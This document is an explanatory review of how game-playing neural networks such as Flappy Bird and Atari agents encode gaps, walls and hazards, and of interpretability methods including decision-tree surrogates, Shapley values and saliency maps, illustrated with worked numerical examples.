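# What Game-Playing Neural Networks Learn: How They Turn Gaps, Walls and Hazards into Actions, and Whether Those Rules Are Stable and Readable

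## Game-playing networks and the three questions asked of them

A game-playing neural network is a program that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a description of the current moment of a game into a move. Researchers let the network play, score its play and adjust the weights until the scores rise. They do not write its rules, so any rule it ends up following about a gap, a wall or a hazard is stored in the weights. Arcade and puzzle games suit the study of these rules because researchers know every object on the screen, can replay any position, and can move a wall or delete an enemy to see how the network responds.

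Research on game-playing neural networks began well before its recent fame. *Neuroevolution in Games* (Risi and Togelius, 2014) surveys about two decades of networks for checkers, car racing, shooting games and Ms. Pac-Man. Most of these networks received measurements that a programmer had prepared. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) dates the shift to screen images to 2013, when graphics processors made it practical for a simple network to learn Atari games from pixels.

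### From observation to action

An *agent* is a program that repeatedly receives an *observation* of a game and chooses an action. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's vocabulary, distinguishes the observation from the state, which is a complete description of the game world. The observation may leave things out, such as a pipe beyond the edge of the screen. The agent's *policy* is the mapping from observations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. At each step the game also returns a reward, a single number, and training aims to maximize the sum of these rewards.

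Flappy Bird is about the smallest useful example. A bird moves forward at constant speed and falls under gravity, a tap makes it jump, and the player must steer it through the gaps in a row of pipes. Vu and Tran (2020), in *FlapAI Bird*, built a network for this game that takes three numbers as input: the horizontal distance to the next pipe, the vertical distance to the bottom pipe, and the bird's velocity. The numbers pass through *layers* of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The first layer after the input has 50 units, the next has 20, and the last has two, whose outputs are the scores for "flap" and "do not flap". The agent takes the action with the higher score.

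These layer sizes give the network 1,262 weights and constants, which make up its entire policy. Suppose the bird is below the gap and falling. The three measurements determine the activity of the 50 units, which determines the activity of the 20, and in a well-trained network the score for "flap" comes out higher. The rule "flap when below the gap" isn't written anywhere in the network, so anyone who wants it in that form has to recover it from the weights or the behaviour.

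### Measurements or pixels

Vu and Tran also built an agent that plays the same game from an 80 by 80 greyscale picture of the screen. It uses a convolutional network, the standard design for images. Such a network uses filters, small grids of weights that slide across the picture and produce one value at each stop. The map of values from one filter is a *channel*. The first layer has 16 filters, each five pixels square, and so produces 16 channels. The second layer runs 32 filters over those and produces 32 channels of 17 by 17 values each. The network computes the two action scores from these 9,248 values and the bird's velocity. Because each filter passes over the whole picture, one that responds to the edge of a pipe does so wherever the pipe stands. Such an edge is a *feature*, meaning a property of the observation that some part of the network responds to.

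The network receives the velocity as a separate number because a still picture shows no motion. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, solved the same problem by stacking the last four frames, each 84 pixels square, as input. Their network has two convolutional layers, a layer of 256 units, and one output for each action the game allows (4 to 18, depending on the game). The same multiplication gives roughly 680,000 weights.

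The inputs also differ in how much the designer has already decided. When an agent receives the distance to a pipe, its designer has decided that pipes matter and where their edges are, and the network only has to learn what to do about them. An agent that receives pixels has to learn to represent gaps from grey values. Risi and Togelius describe designs in between, such as rangefinders, which return the distance to the nearest object in a given direction, and pathfinding sensors, which return the length of the shortest route to, say, a ghost. Most of the Ms. Pac-Man networks in their survey have one input for the nearest dangerous ghost and another for the nearest edible one, so the programmer, rather than the network, distinguished hazard from prey.

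### Training by evolution and by reinforcement

Neuroevolution applies evolution to a population of neural networks. Each network plays the game and earns a score, its fitness. The better networks then supply the next generation, through copies with small random changes to the weights (mutation) and mixtures of two parents' weights (crossover). This repeats for hundreds or thousands of generations. Selection depends only on the score, so any rule that earns points can survive. In *Experiential Robot Learning with Accelerated Neuroevolution*, Aly and Dugan (2018) used a baseline Flappy Bird network with seven hidden units and three inputs: the distance to the nearest pipe, the height of the gap and the height of the bird. Their own version evolves 50 larger networks at a time. It keeps the best one unchanged, breeds the others with it by taking weights alternately from each parent, and gives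 each weight a 5% chance of mutation, which rises whenever the scores stagnate. Some methods alter the wiring as well as the weights. NEAT is the best known, and *Playing a 2D Game Indefinitely using NEAT and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies it to Flappy Bird, using the number of pipes the bird passes as the fitness.

Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single network step by step, using the rewards it earns by playing. Vu and Tran's agent receives +5 for passing a pipe, −1000 for hitting one, and +0.5 for each frame it survives. They use Q-learning, in which the network predicts the total reward still to come for each action *a* in situation *s*, written Q(s, a). The reward *r* that arrives one step later, plus the highest value the network predicts for the new situation *s′*, gives a better estimate of that total. Training therefore adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference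 between Q(s, a) and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. When the bird hits a pipe, the target for its last action is −1000, so the prediction for that action falls. In later games, this lower prediction feeds into the targets for the frames before it, and the penalty eventually affects the predictions for a frame in which a flap would still have helped.

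The choice of training method does not depend on the type of observation. Vu and Tran used reinforcement learning with both measurements and pixels, and *Back to Basics* (2018) uses evolution to train networks that play Atari games from screen pixels.

### Action values and action probabilities

Two families of reinforcement learning recur in the research on what agents learn. The network of Mnih and colleagues is the original deep Q-network, or DQN. It learns action values, as in the Flappy Bird example, and its policy is to take the action with the largest value. During training it acts entirely at random at first, then less and less often, down to one step in ten after a million frames. It stores past steps and learns from random samples of them, so that one stretch of play does not dominate the weights. The better-known 2015 version covers 49 games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning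 For Economics* (2026) describes that version as having three convolutional layers and computing its targets with a frozen copy of the network, which is refreshed only periodically so that the targets do not shift with every adjustment.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which learns action probabilities directly. In a game with a fixed list of moves, the network's last layer gives each action a score. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so scores of 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. The agent chooses its action at random according to these probabilities. PPO also trains a *value function*, which estimates the reward still to come from the present position. If an action turns out better than this estimate, training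 makes it more likely in that situation, and if worse, less likely.

PPO also limits the size of each change. It compares an action's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive to push their ratio outside a band around 1, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If an action turned out well and had a probability of 40%, there is no incentive in that round to raise it above 48%. The probability can still pass 48%, because the weights that set it also set all the others, so updates for other actions can move it too.

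An analysis of these agents has to distinguish between the two designs. A PPO agent outputs a value estimate and a probability for each move, and one can change without the other. For example, an approaching enemy may lower the value estimate without changing the move probabilities. A DQN agent chooses its move only by comparing values. If "left" is valued at 10.1 and "right" at 10.0, a very small change in the weights can reverse the choice while hardly altering the network's estimate of the position.

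### The games

Besides Flappy Bird, a handful of games supply most of the evidence.

- In CoinRun, which Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed, a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to a single coin at the far right, the only source of reward.
- Pong is a table-tennis game in which each side moves a paddle to keep the ball from getting past.
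- In Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks.
- Ms. Pac-Man eats pills in a maze while avoiding ghosts, which she can eat for a short time after swallowing a power pill.
- Maze games ask only for a route to a goal, though the agent may not have the whole maze in view: in the version by Cobbe and colleagues it observes a patch of nine by nine cells around itself.
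- Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back, so that one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

A program builds each CoinRun level at random. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends this method, called procedural generation, to a collection of games.

### What is encoded, whether it is stable, and whether people can read it

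One can ask what any trained agent encodes about the objects in its game, whether what it has learned is stable, and whether a person can understand it.

"The network encodes the coin" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that the coin is *present*, meaning that an analyst can work out where it is from the activity somewhere in the network. Later layers may or may not do anything with that information. A stronger claim is that the network *uses* it. The evidence for this is an intervention, in which someone deliberately changes the activity that carries the coin's position and the action changes as a result. Even then, the observer may be wrong about why the network uses the information. In CoinRun the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that runs right and picks it up may be heading for the coin, heading for the end of the level, or just running right.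 All three look the same in ordinary levels. The network could even have a coin detector and use it only as a sign that the level is nearly over. Telling these explanations apart requires a level with the coin somewhere other than the end.

Stability has four senses, and researchers do not always say which one they mean. The first is stability under small changes to the image, such as a recoloured background or a little noise, that leave the game and the right move unchanged. The second is stability under changes to the game, such as a new level, a faster enemy or a narrower gap. Cobbe and colleagues test for this by training an agent on one set of CoinRun levels and measuring its performance, without further training, on levels it has never met. Success on the new levels is called *transfer*. The third is stability from one training update to the next. An analyst normally studies a single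 snapshot of the weights, and the next update may change the preferred action in many situations without any gain in score, an effect known as policy churn. This is a concern because, as Mnih and colleagues point out, when the preferred action switches from left to right, the experience the agent learns from next switches too. The fourth is stability from one training run to another, with different random starting weights or different training levels. Cobbe and colleagues ran their main CoinRun experiment five times, with new training levels each time, and Aly and Dugan plotted their Flappy Bird runs separately.

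An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Playing a 2D Game Indefinitely using NEAT and Reinforcement Learning* gives its Flappy Bird network the bird's height and its distances to the top and bottom pipes. The gap is always 320 pixels, so either distance determines the other. One training run could produce a network that keeps the bird 160 pixels above the bottom pipe, and another a network that keeps it 160 pixels below the top pipe. Both would fly through the middle, so their scores in the training game would not reveal that they follow different rules. Recolouring the screen would not affect either network, since neither receives an image. But if the gap were narrowed to 150 pixels, the first would hit the top pipe and the second would hit the bottom one.

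Whether people can read such rules depends first on the network's size. A person can write out a network with three inputs and seven hidden units in full, but this is impractical with 680,000 weights. Risi and Togelius, who favour evolved networks, concede that a human cannot easily work out what they do by looking at them. Researchers usually explain a large network through something simpler, such as a picture of which parts of the screen affect the output, or a short list of rules that imitates the network. The picture or list may be clear and still misdescribe the network. Asking a person to predict what the agent will do in a position new to both of them tests understanding better than asking whether the person feels they understand.

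## Policies small enough to read whole

A learned rule about gaps should be easiest to read directly from a network that uses only a handful of hand-chosen measurements. The baseline Flappy Bird network of Aly and Dugan takes three numbers and passes them through seven hidden units. With a single output, it has 36 weights and constants, few enough to print on two lines. Their own version has 50 hidden units and 251 weights and constants.

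### Evolved controllers with hand-chosen sensors

Neither of the evolved Flappy Bird studies examined the weights of the networks it produced. Aly and Dugan measured the average score per network in each generation. Their method scored between 1.7 and 7.1 times as high as the baseline and needed only 75 generations. The baseline runs varied widely, and one started well but then got worse. The average shows how fast a population improves, but it doesn't show what rule the best network follows. Aly and Dugan judged whether an agent could play at all by watching it.

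*Playing a 2D Game Indefinitely using NEAT and Reinforcement Learning* compares populations of 20 to 160 networks over 50 generations. The average score rises from 158 with 20 networks to 294 with 160, and the best score rises from 583 to 1,025. The rise is uneven, as a population of 120 never scored above 544. The paper's text gives 100 as the size with the highest average, but its results table gives 160. The paper includes the weights of one small network, but only to illustrate how mutation adds and removes connections. It doesn't establish whether the evolved birds aimed for the middle of the gap or kept a fixed distance from one of the pipes.

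Super Mario Bros. is a harder case because it combines gaps in the ground, walls and moving enemies. Togelius, Karakovskiy and colleagues (2009) applied evolution to the game in *Super Mario Evolution*. *Evolving Mario to Maximize Coin Score Using Neat and Novelty* describes an agent that receives a grid of nearby objects and enemies instead of the whole screen. The grid is centred on Mario and measures three by three, five by five or seven by seven cells. If objects and enemies have separate maps, the largest grid supplies 98 inputs, and every hidden unit has 98 incoming weights. A gap appears in the grid only as a run of cells without ground, so the network has to combine several inputs to detect it.

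*Imitating human playing styles in Super Mario Bros* measures how closely an agent's path through a level resembles the recorded paths of human players. An agent produced by neuroevolution came closest, both on that measure and in the opinion of human spectators. Similar paths can still have different causes, as a much smaller example shows.

### A worked example

The following controller is invented, but a Flappy Bird network with no hidden layer would have this form. Heights run from 0 at the bottom of the screen to 1 at the top. Let *y* be the bird's height minus the height of the gap's centre, and let *d* be the horizontal distance to the pipe. The controller flaps if

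−4y − 0.5d + 0.1 > 0.

At y = 0.1 and d = 0.4, the bird is above the centre of the gap and the sum is −0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.5, so it does not flap. At y = −0.15 and the same distance, the sum is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, so it flaps. Solving for *y* gives a more readable rule, which is to flap when y is less than 0.025 − 0.125d. This threshold is 0.1 below the centre of the gap when the pipe is a full unit away, and rises to 0.025 above the centre as the bird arrives. The bird therefore stays near the middle of the gap, and a little lower while the pipe is far off.

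A controller could also ignore the pipes and flap whenever the bird is below height 0.5. Suppose each opening is 0.3 tall and its centre is always between 0.4 and 0.6 in training. The lowest opening then runs from 0.25 to 0.55 and the highest from 0.45 to 0.75. Height 0.5 is inside both, so a bird that stays less than 0.05 from that height clears every pipe. This is a *shortcut*, a rule that works in training because two things happen to go together there. Here, the opening always includes the middle of the screen.

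Both controllers get a perfect training score, but they behave differently when the gap is centred on 0.8 and runs from 0.65 to 0.95. The one that tracks the gap climbs towards it, while the one that stays near 0.5 hits the pipe.

The difference would also be visible in the weights of a network this small. If the inputs are the bird's height and the gap's height, as in Aly and Dugan's network, both rules give the bird's height a weight of −4. The gap-tracking rule gives the gap's height a weight of +4, while the fixed-height rule gives it a weight of zero.

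### Different weights, same behaviour

A hidden layer makes the weights much harder to interpret. Each hidden unit multiplies its activity by an outgoing weight and adds the result to the output, so the order of the units doesn't matter. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but leaves the action in every position the same. Six hidden units can be arranged in 6! = 720 orders without changing the policy's actions.

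The signs of the weights are just as arbitrary in some networks. The NEAT network for Flappy Bird passes each unit's sum through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and satisfies tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Reversing the sign of everything that enters a unit therefore reverses the sign of its output, and reversing the outgoing weight as well cancels the effect, just as 2 × tanh(3y) equals −2 × tanh(−3y) for every *y*. Six units allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations of reversals. Together with the 720 orderings of the units, this makes 720 × 64 = 46,080 networks that behave identically, provided that no two units are copies of each other and none is idle.

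The units in Vu and Tran's Flappy Bird network output zero for any negative sum, so reversing signs would change their behaviour. But doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The same holds for any other positive factor, so infinitely many sets of weights produce the same outputs.

Comparing two training runs weight by weight is a mistake because the numbering of the units is arbitrary. If unit 3 responds to the gap in one run and unit 5 does so in another, the networks may differ only in how their units are numbered. This also affects evolution by crossover. If two equivalent parents have their units in different orders, a child that takes alternate weights from each may behave like neither.

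Comparing behaviour is safer. With two measurements, an analyst can do this almost exhaustively by trying 100 values of *y* and 100 values of *d* and recording each network's action in all 10,000 positions. The two invented controllers depend on different heights, so to compare them the analyst needs a grid with the bird's height and the gap's height as separate inputs. The grid must also include gaps that training never produced, since the controllers differ most there. Three measurements give a million positions, which is still manageable. Sixteen would give 10³², so the analyst has to choose which ones to try.

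### Fitting a tree to a network

For larger networks, researchers often fit a *surrogate policy*, a simpler model such as a decision tree or a formula that imitates the network's choices. They usually measure its success by *fidelity*, the share of positions in which the surrogate chooses the same action as the network.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an early method of this kind that produces decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as whether the ball is above the paddle, and every branch ends in an action.

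1. The trained network plays several games, and a program records each position with the network's action.
2. The program draws a training set from these records, favouring positions in which a mistake would be costly, and fits a tree to it with a standard algorithm.
3. The tree plays the next games. The program records the positions that come up and labels each one with the action the network would have chosen there.
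4. The new records join the old ones, and steps 2 and 3 repeat. At the end the program keeps the best tree.

Step 3, which comes from an older method called DAGGER, is needed because an imperfect tree soon reaches positions that the network never reached in its games. Records of those games therefore contain no examples of how to recover from such positions.

VIPER adds the weighting in step 2. A position's weight is the value of following the network from there, minus the value of the worst available action. Take a Pong example with invented figures. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the right move is worth 0.9 and the worst −0.8, so the weight is 1.7. When the ball is travelling away, the two values are 0.50 and 0.48, so the weight is 0.02. The program therefore samples the first position 85 times as often as the second. For networks that output probabilities instead of values,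 VIPER uses the logarithms of the probabilities.

Bastani and colleagues applied VIPER to a deep Q-network that earned the maximum score of 21 at Atari Pong. After 80 rounds of ten games each, they had a tree that also scored 21. Of its 769 nodes, 384 are tests and 385 are final actions. A tree with 127 nodes scored 20, and one with 31 nodes broke even. DAGGER, which lacks VIPER's weighting, needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score.

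The size of a tree depends partly on the method used to build it. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are smaller than DAGGER's but still fall short of the best possible trade-off between size and performance. A large tree is therefore weak evidence that the network's own rule is complicated.

Reading 384 tests is unlikely to give anyone a clear idea of how to play Pong. Bastani and colleagues instead wanted to prove things about a policy, which is much faster with trees than with networks. For each of five positions, they computed in under three seconds how far the measurements could shift before the tree's action changed. On a neural network for the same game, a standard verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the positions and timed out on the fifth after an hour.

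Bastani and colleagues also tried a toy version of Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent. The network and a 31-node tree fitted to it each played perfectly over 50 games. They used a theorem prover to search the whole range of starting positions and found one from which the tree can lose. If the ball sets off close to one side, the paddle can jitter back and forth and let it past. The original network did not have this fault, though they had no way of knowing whether it had others. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed the fault, as did making the paddle slightly longer, and the prover confirmed that with either change the tree never loses.

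### Shapley values

Some later methods also use the Shapley value to calculate how much each input contributes to a decision. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's earnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and the earnings are the policy's output, such as the probability of flapping.

An invented example shows how to calculate Shapley values. Suppose a Flappy Bird agent has two inputs, its offset from the gap and its distance to the pipe, and flaps in 30% of the positions it visits. It flaps in 80% of those with the present offset and 40% of those with the present distance. Given both, it always flaps. Learning the offset first raises the figure by 50 points, from 30 to 80, and learning it second raises the figure by 60, from 40 to 100. The offset's Shapley value is the mean of the two, 55 points. The distance adds 10 points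 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 15. Together they account for the 70 points between 30% and 100%.

With *n* inputs, the same averaging covers every order in which they could arrive. The Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every set *C* of inputs that leaves out *i*, |C| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(C) is the policy's average output when only the inputs in *C* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *C* come before *i*.

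The number of sets doubles with each added input, from 4 for two inputs to 65,536 for 16. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the computation this requires as an obstacle to using the method at all, and propose a faster approximation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the widely used SHAP method saves time by sampling only some of the sets.

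Defining v(C) is harder, because a network cannot run with some of its inputs missing. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were incorrect or incomplete. The methods below use the definition from the example above, which averages over the positions the agent actually visits. This avoids impossible combinations of inputs but has a drawback when two inputs always change together.

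The NEAT network for Flappy Bird takes two pipe distances as inputs, and because the gap is fixed, each distance determines the other. If the network used only the distance to the bottom pipe, both distances would still be equally informative about the action and would receive the same Shapley value. A network that used only the top pipe would get the same result, although the two networks would behave differently once the gap narrowed. Shapley values of this kind therefore show which inputs carry information about the action, but not whether the network uses them.

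### From SILVER to ReShap

Nobody can predict an agent's next move in one position from a list of contributions for another. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) raise this objection in *From Explainability to Interpretability* and try to derive a complete policy from such lists. Their method, which later papers call SILVER, computes the Shapley values of all the inputs for each recorded position and sorts the resulting lists into as many groups as there are actions. It then finds the lists about halfway between two groups and looks up the positions they came from, where the policy should be close to undecided. A formula fitted to these positions describes the border between two actions.

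Li and colleagues tested SILVER on two classic control tasks and report that it preserves the original agents' performance. In one, CartPole, the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. The result for CartPole is a weighted sum of four quantities: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed of rotation. Anyone can read it at least well enough to see which quantity counts for more.

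SILVER has difficulty with games that have more actions, because one position may lie near several groups. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to two Atari games by running the network at each border position to get its action. A convolutional network first reduces the screen to 16 numbers, which serve as the inputs. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and so 36 pairs of actions, each with one border position, which means its surrogate rests on only 36 examples, drawn from 1,000 games. RoadRunner, in which a bird flees a coyote and collects seed, has 18 actions and 153 pairs.

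*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the border positions. It records every position in 1,000 games with the network's action and fits a surrogate to all of them. It still computes Shapley values, but only to describe the policy, not to fit the surrogate. The resulting tree imitates recorded moves, much like VIPER's, but the method lacks VIPER's third step, in which the tree plays and the network supplies corrections.

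Qian and colleagues compared trees with two other kinds of surrogate. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum for each action and turns the sums into probabilities. Linear regression computes one weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest action number. They fitted all three surrogates to DQN and PPO agents, and to agents trained with A2C, another method that learns action probabilities and a value function. They also added a third task, LunarLander, where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft gently. The table gives each surrogate's return (total reward) as a share of the network's.

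| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

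Linear regression fails because action numbers are only labels. The midpoint between action 4 and action 12 is action 8, which may be an unrelated move. The table omits the A2C agents for the two Atari games because each pressed the same button throughout. Any surrogate matches such an agent perfectly, so a fidelity of 100% may only mean that the agent never changed its action.

The trees are also larger than they look in print. Qian and colleagues show them cut to three levels of tests, or at most seven tests per tree, but the returns in the table come from the full trees.

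### Whether the tree explains the network

The results above give several reasons to doubt that a good surrogate explains the network, though the case for treating it as an explanation is reasonable. If a tree chooses the same move as the network in nearly every position and plays as well, its tests may seem to capture what the network has learned.

A simple policy's fidelity, meaning how often it chooses the same action as the network, can be a poor guide to how well it plays. Qian and Zhao found that logistic regression agreed with their PPO agent in 82.9% of Ms. Pac-Man positions but played badly. In RoadRunner, a tree agreed with the DQN agent in only 54.7% of positions but played better than the agent. In LunarLander, Qian and colleagues' tree matched the DQN agent in 78.0% of positions but achieved less than half its return, while logistic regression matched it in 73.0% and achieved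 nearly double its return. Because the logistic regression lands the craft so much better than the network does, it can't be an accurate account of how the network lands it.

Bastani and colleagues use an artificial corridor to show how poorly agreement between policies can predict reward. The best policy is to walk left and turn down just before the end, where a large reward waits. Always walking left matches this policy everywhere except at the turn, but earns nothing. A policy that always walks right matches it almost nowhere, yet earns nearly the full amount because there is a slightly smaller reward at the right-hand end. Two policies that agree 99% of the time still differ on about ten moves in a game of 1,000 steps, and one different move can lose a point in Pong.

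High scores on both measures would not show that a tree has captured the agent's rule, because both are usually computed on positions from ordinary play. Suppose an agent tracks the gap in Flappy Bird, and every gap in the recorded games is centred on 0.5. Ignoring the small effect of distance, a tree with the single test "is the bird below 0.5?" would agree with the agent every time, and it is the simplest tree that fits the records. If the gap moved to 0.8, the agent would climb, but the tree would steer the bird into the pipe. Conversely, an agent that only holds its height could yield a tree that tests the bird's offset from the gap, which would make the agent look more capable than it is.

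This happened with the toy Pong tree. It and the network both played perfectly until the theorem prover found a starting position that the test games had missed. CartPole is a milder case. In the formulas that Qian and colleagues list for PPO, SILVER gives the pole's angle and its speed of rotation equal weight, while ReShap gives the angle 6.5 times as much weight as the speed. The two methods had similar scores, which don't show which formula is closer to the agent's own rule.

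It is therefore better to treat a surrogate as a hypothesis about the network. A tree that tests only the bird's height predicts that raising the gap won't change the agent's action at a given height, and an experimenter can test this by raising the gap. Measuring fidelity separately in ordinary and altered positions would show how widely the hypothesis holds.

### Features with and without names

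Even a tree with perfect fidelity explains little if nobody knows what the features it tests mean. One path that Qian and colleagues trace for Ms. Pac-Man leads to action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Of the 76,141 recorded positions that end there, 99.7% have that action. A reader can follow the path without learning whether a ghost was near. Qian and colleagues also had a language model put the path into plain English, but the result only repeats the three comparisons. They name the missing meaning of the features as a limitation of the method.

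The same kind of tree becomes readable for LunarLander, where the inputs are physical measurements. One path tests whether the vertical velocity is at most −0.05, the rotation speed is at most 0.02, and the vertical velocity is at most −0.1, and then fires the main engine. The craft is falling too fast, so the engine slows it. The Shapley values are consistent with this reading, since vertical velocity has the largest value for all three agents.

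In the Atari games, the tree covers only the last part of the decision. A convolutional network still turns the screen into the 16 numbers, and it is as hard to read as before. VIPER's Pong tree has a similar limit, because it takes the ball's coordinates as input while the deep Q-network it imitates takes pictures. The tree shows which ball positions lead to which moves, but not how the network locates the ball or whether a change of background would stop the network from finding it.

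Another option is to give the policy named inputs from the start, as Delfosse and colleagues did in 2024 with SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents). The first stage turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position. The next stage computes relations that people have listed in advance, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. The part that chooses the action receives only these named quantities, which is why the design is called a bottleneck. A decision tree fitted to that part tests things a person can picture, such as the height of the ball relative to the paddle.

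Relying on named quantities has drawbacks. If the list has no relation for the width of a gap, the agent can't learn a rule about it except through other quantities that happen to reflect it, and if the first stage misplaces an object, the error carries through every later stage. Named quantities don't prevent shortcuts either. A SCoBot could learn to hold the bird at height 0.5 as easily as any other agent. But its tree would then test the bird's height and not the gap's, so an analyst could suspect the shortcut before seeing the agent fail. The analyst could then choose an altered game that would expose it, as experiments with SCoBots in modified versions of Pong have done.

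## Heat maps of what the agent responds to on the screen

Researchers often study how a network responds to the picture by drawing a *saliency map*. This is a heat map, usually laid over the game screen, that shows how much each part of the screen affects the network's output. Most methods alter the picture one piece at a time and measure how much the output changes. They differ in what they alter and which part of the output they measure.

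### Gradients

The cheapest method calculates how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, describe it as treating the network as roughly linear near the present picture s₀:

Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, with w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s = s₀.

The term wᵀs multiplies each pixel's brightness by its entry in *w* and adds up the products. If a pixel's entry is 0.5, raising its brightness by 0.1 raises the action's value by about 0.05. A program computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network, much like the calculation that adjusts the weights in training, and draws their sizes as a map.

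The approximation holds only for tiny changes, and many tiny changes together can produce a picture that no game would display. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) blame this for the poor quality of gradient maps. Iyer and colleagues show a gradient map for Ms. Pac-Man that marks a vague region of the maze, so readers can't tell which objects affected the move.

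### Blurring a patch

Greydanus and colleagues blur one small patch of the screen at a time. Let *I* be the current frame, *A* a blurred copy of it, and *M* a mask with values close to 1 at the pixel (i, j) that fall towards 0 within a few pixels. The altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Near (i, j) the altered frame is blurred, and elsewhere it matches the original. If the ball is at (i, j), the network can no longer tell exactly where it is. Greydanus and colleagues prefer a blur to a grey square because a square adds edges of its own, to which the network may also respond.

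The saliency at (i, j) is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

where π(I) is the list of action scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities, and ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences. A second map uses the value function in the same way, with ½ (V(I) − V(I′))². Greydanus and colleagues compute both at every fifth pixel, which on their 80 by 80 screen means running the network on 256 altered versions of each frame.

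Suppose a Pong agent gives "up" a score of 2, "stay" a score of 1 and "down" a score of 0. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 1, 1 and 0. Only the score for "up" changes, and it changes by 1, so the saliency is ½ × 1² = 0.5. Blurring an empty patch changes none of the scores, so the saliency there is 0.

Now suppose that blurring the points display raises all three scores by 1. Its saliency is ½ × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, three times that of the ball, so it is the brightest spot on the map. But softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the blur doesn't change the agent's probability of making each move.

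### Masking whole objects

Iyer and colleagues developed a method that works on objects instead of patches. A program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures of ghosts, pellets and so on, and then paints over it in the background colour. The object's saliency is

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a),

where s′ is the screen without the object. Because the difference isn't squared, it keeps its sign. If moving right is worth 4 with a ghost on the screen and 7 without it, the ghost's saliency is −3. Iyer and colleagues read a negative value as a "bad" object and a positive one as a "good" object, so the map can separate hazards from prizes.

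The map covers only the objects on the programmer's list. It leaves out gaps between pipes and holes in the ground because they contain no object to paint over.

### Keeping only effects on the chosen action

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) criticize both earlier methods for marking things that have little to do with the chosen move. In their example, the chess program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps two black pieces. Both methods mark the white queen, which takes no part in the trap, because removing it lowers the value of every move. The method of Greydanus and colleagues also marks a black pawn, because removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive.

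Their own method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), has three steps.

1. It applies softmax to the action values and measures how much the chosen action's share falls when a feature is removed. This drop is Δp.
2. It leaves out the chosen action, applies softmax to the rest, and measures how much their shares change. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero if the shares stay the same. It then sets K = 1/(1 + D).
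3. It combines the two numbers in S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp), their harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low.

For the invented Pong agent, blurring the ball lowers the share of "up" from 0.67 to 0.42, so Δp is 0.24 (calculated from the unrounded shares). The ratio of "stay" to "down" doesn't change, so K is 1 and S is 0.39. The table also includes a case in which blurring the opponent's paddle swaps the scores of the two rejected actions.

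| Region blurred | Scores for up, stay, down | Saliency by blurring | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Points display | 3, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Opponent's paddle | 2, 0, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

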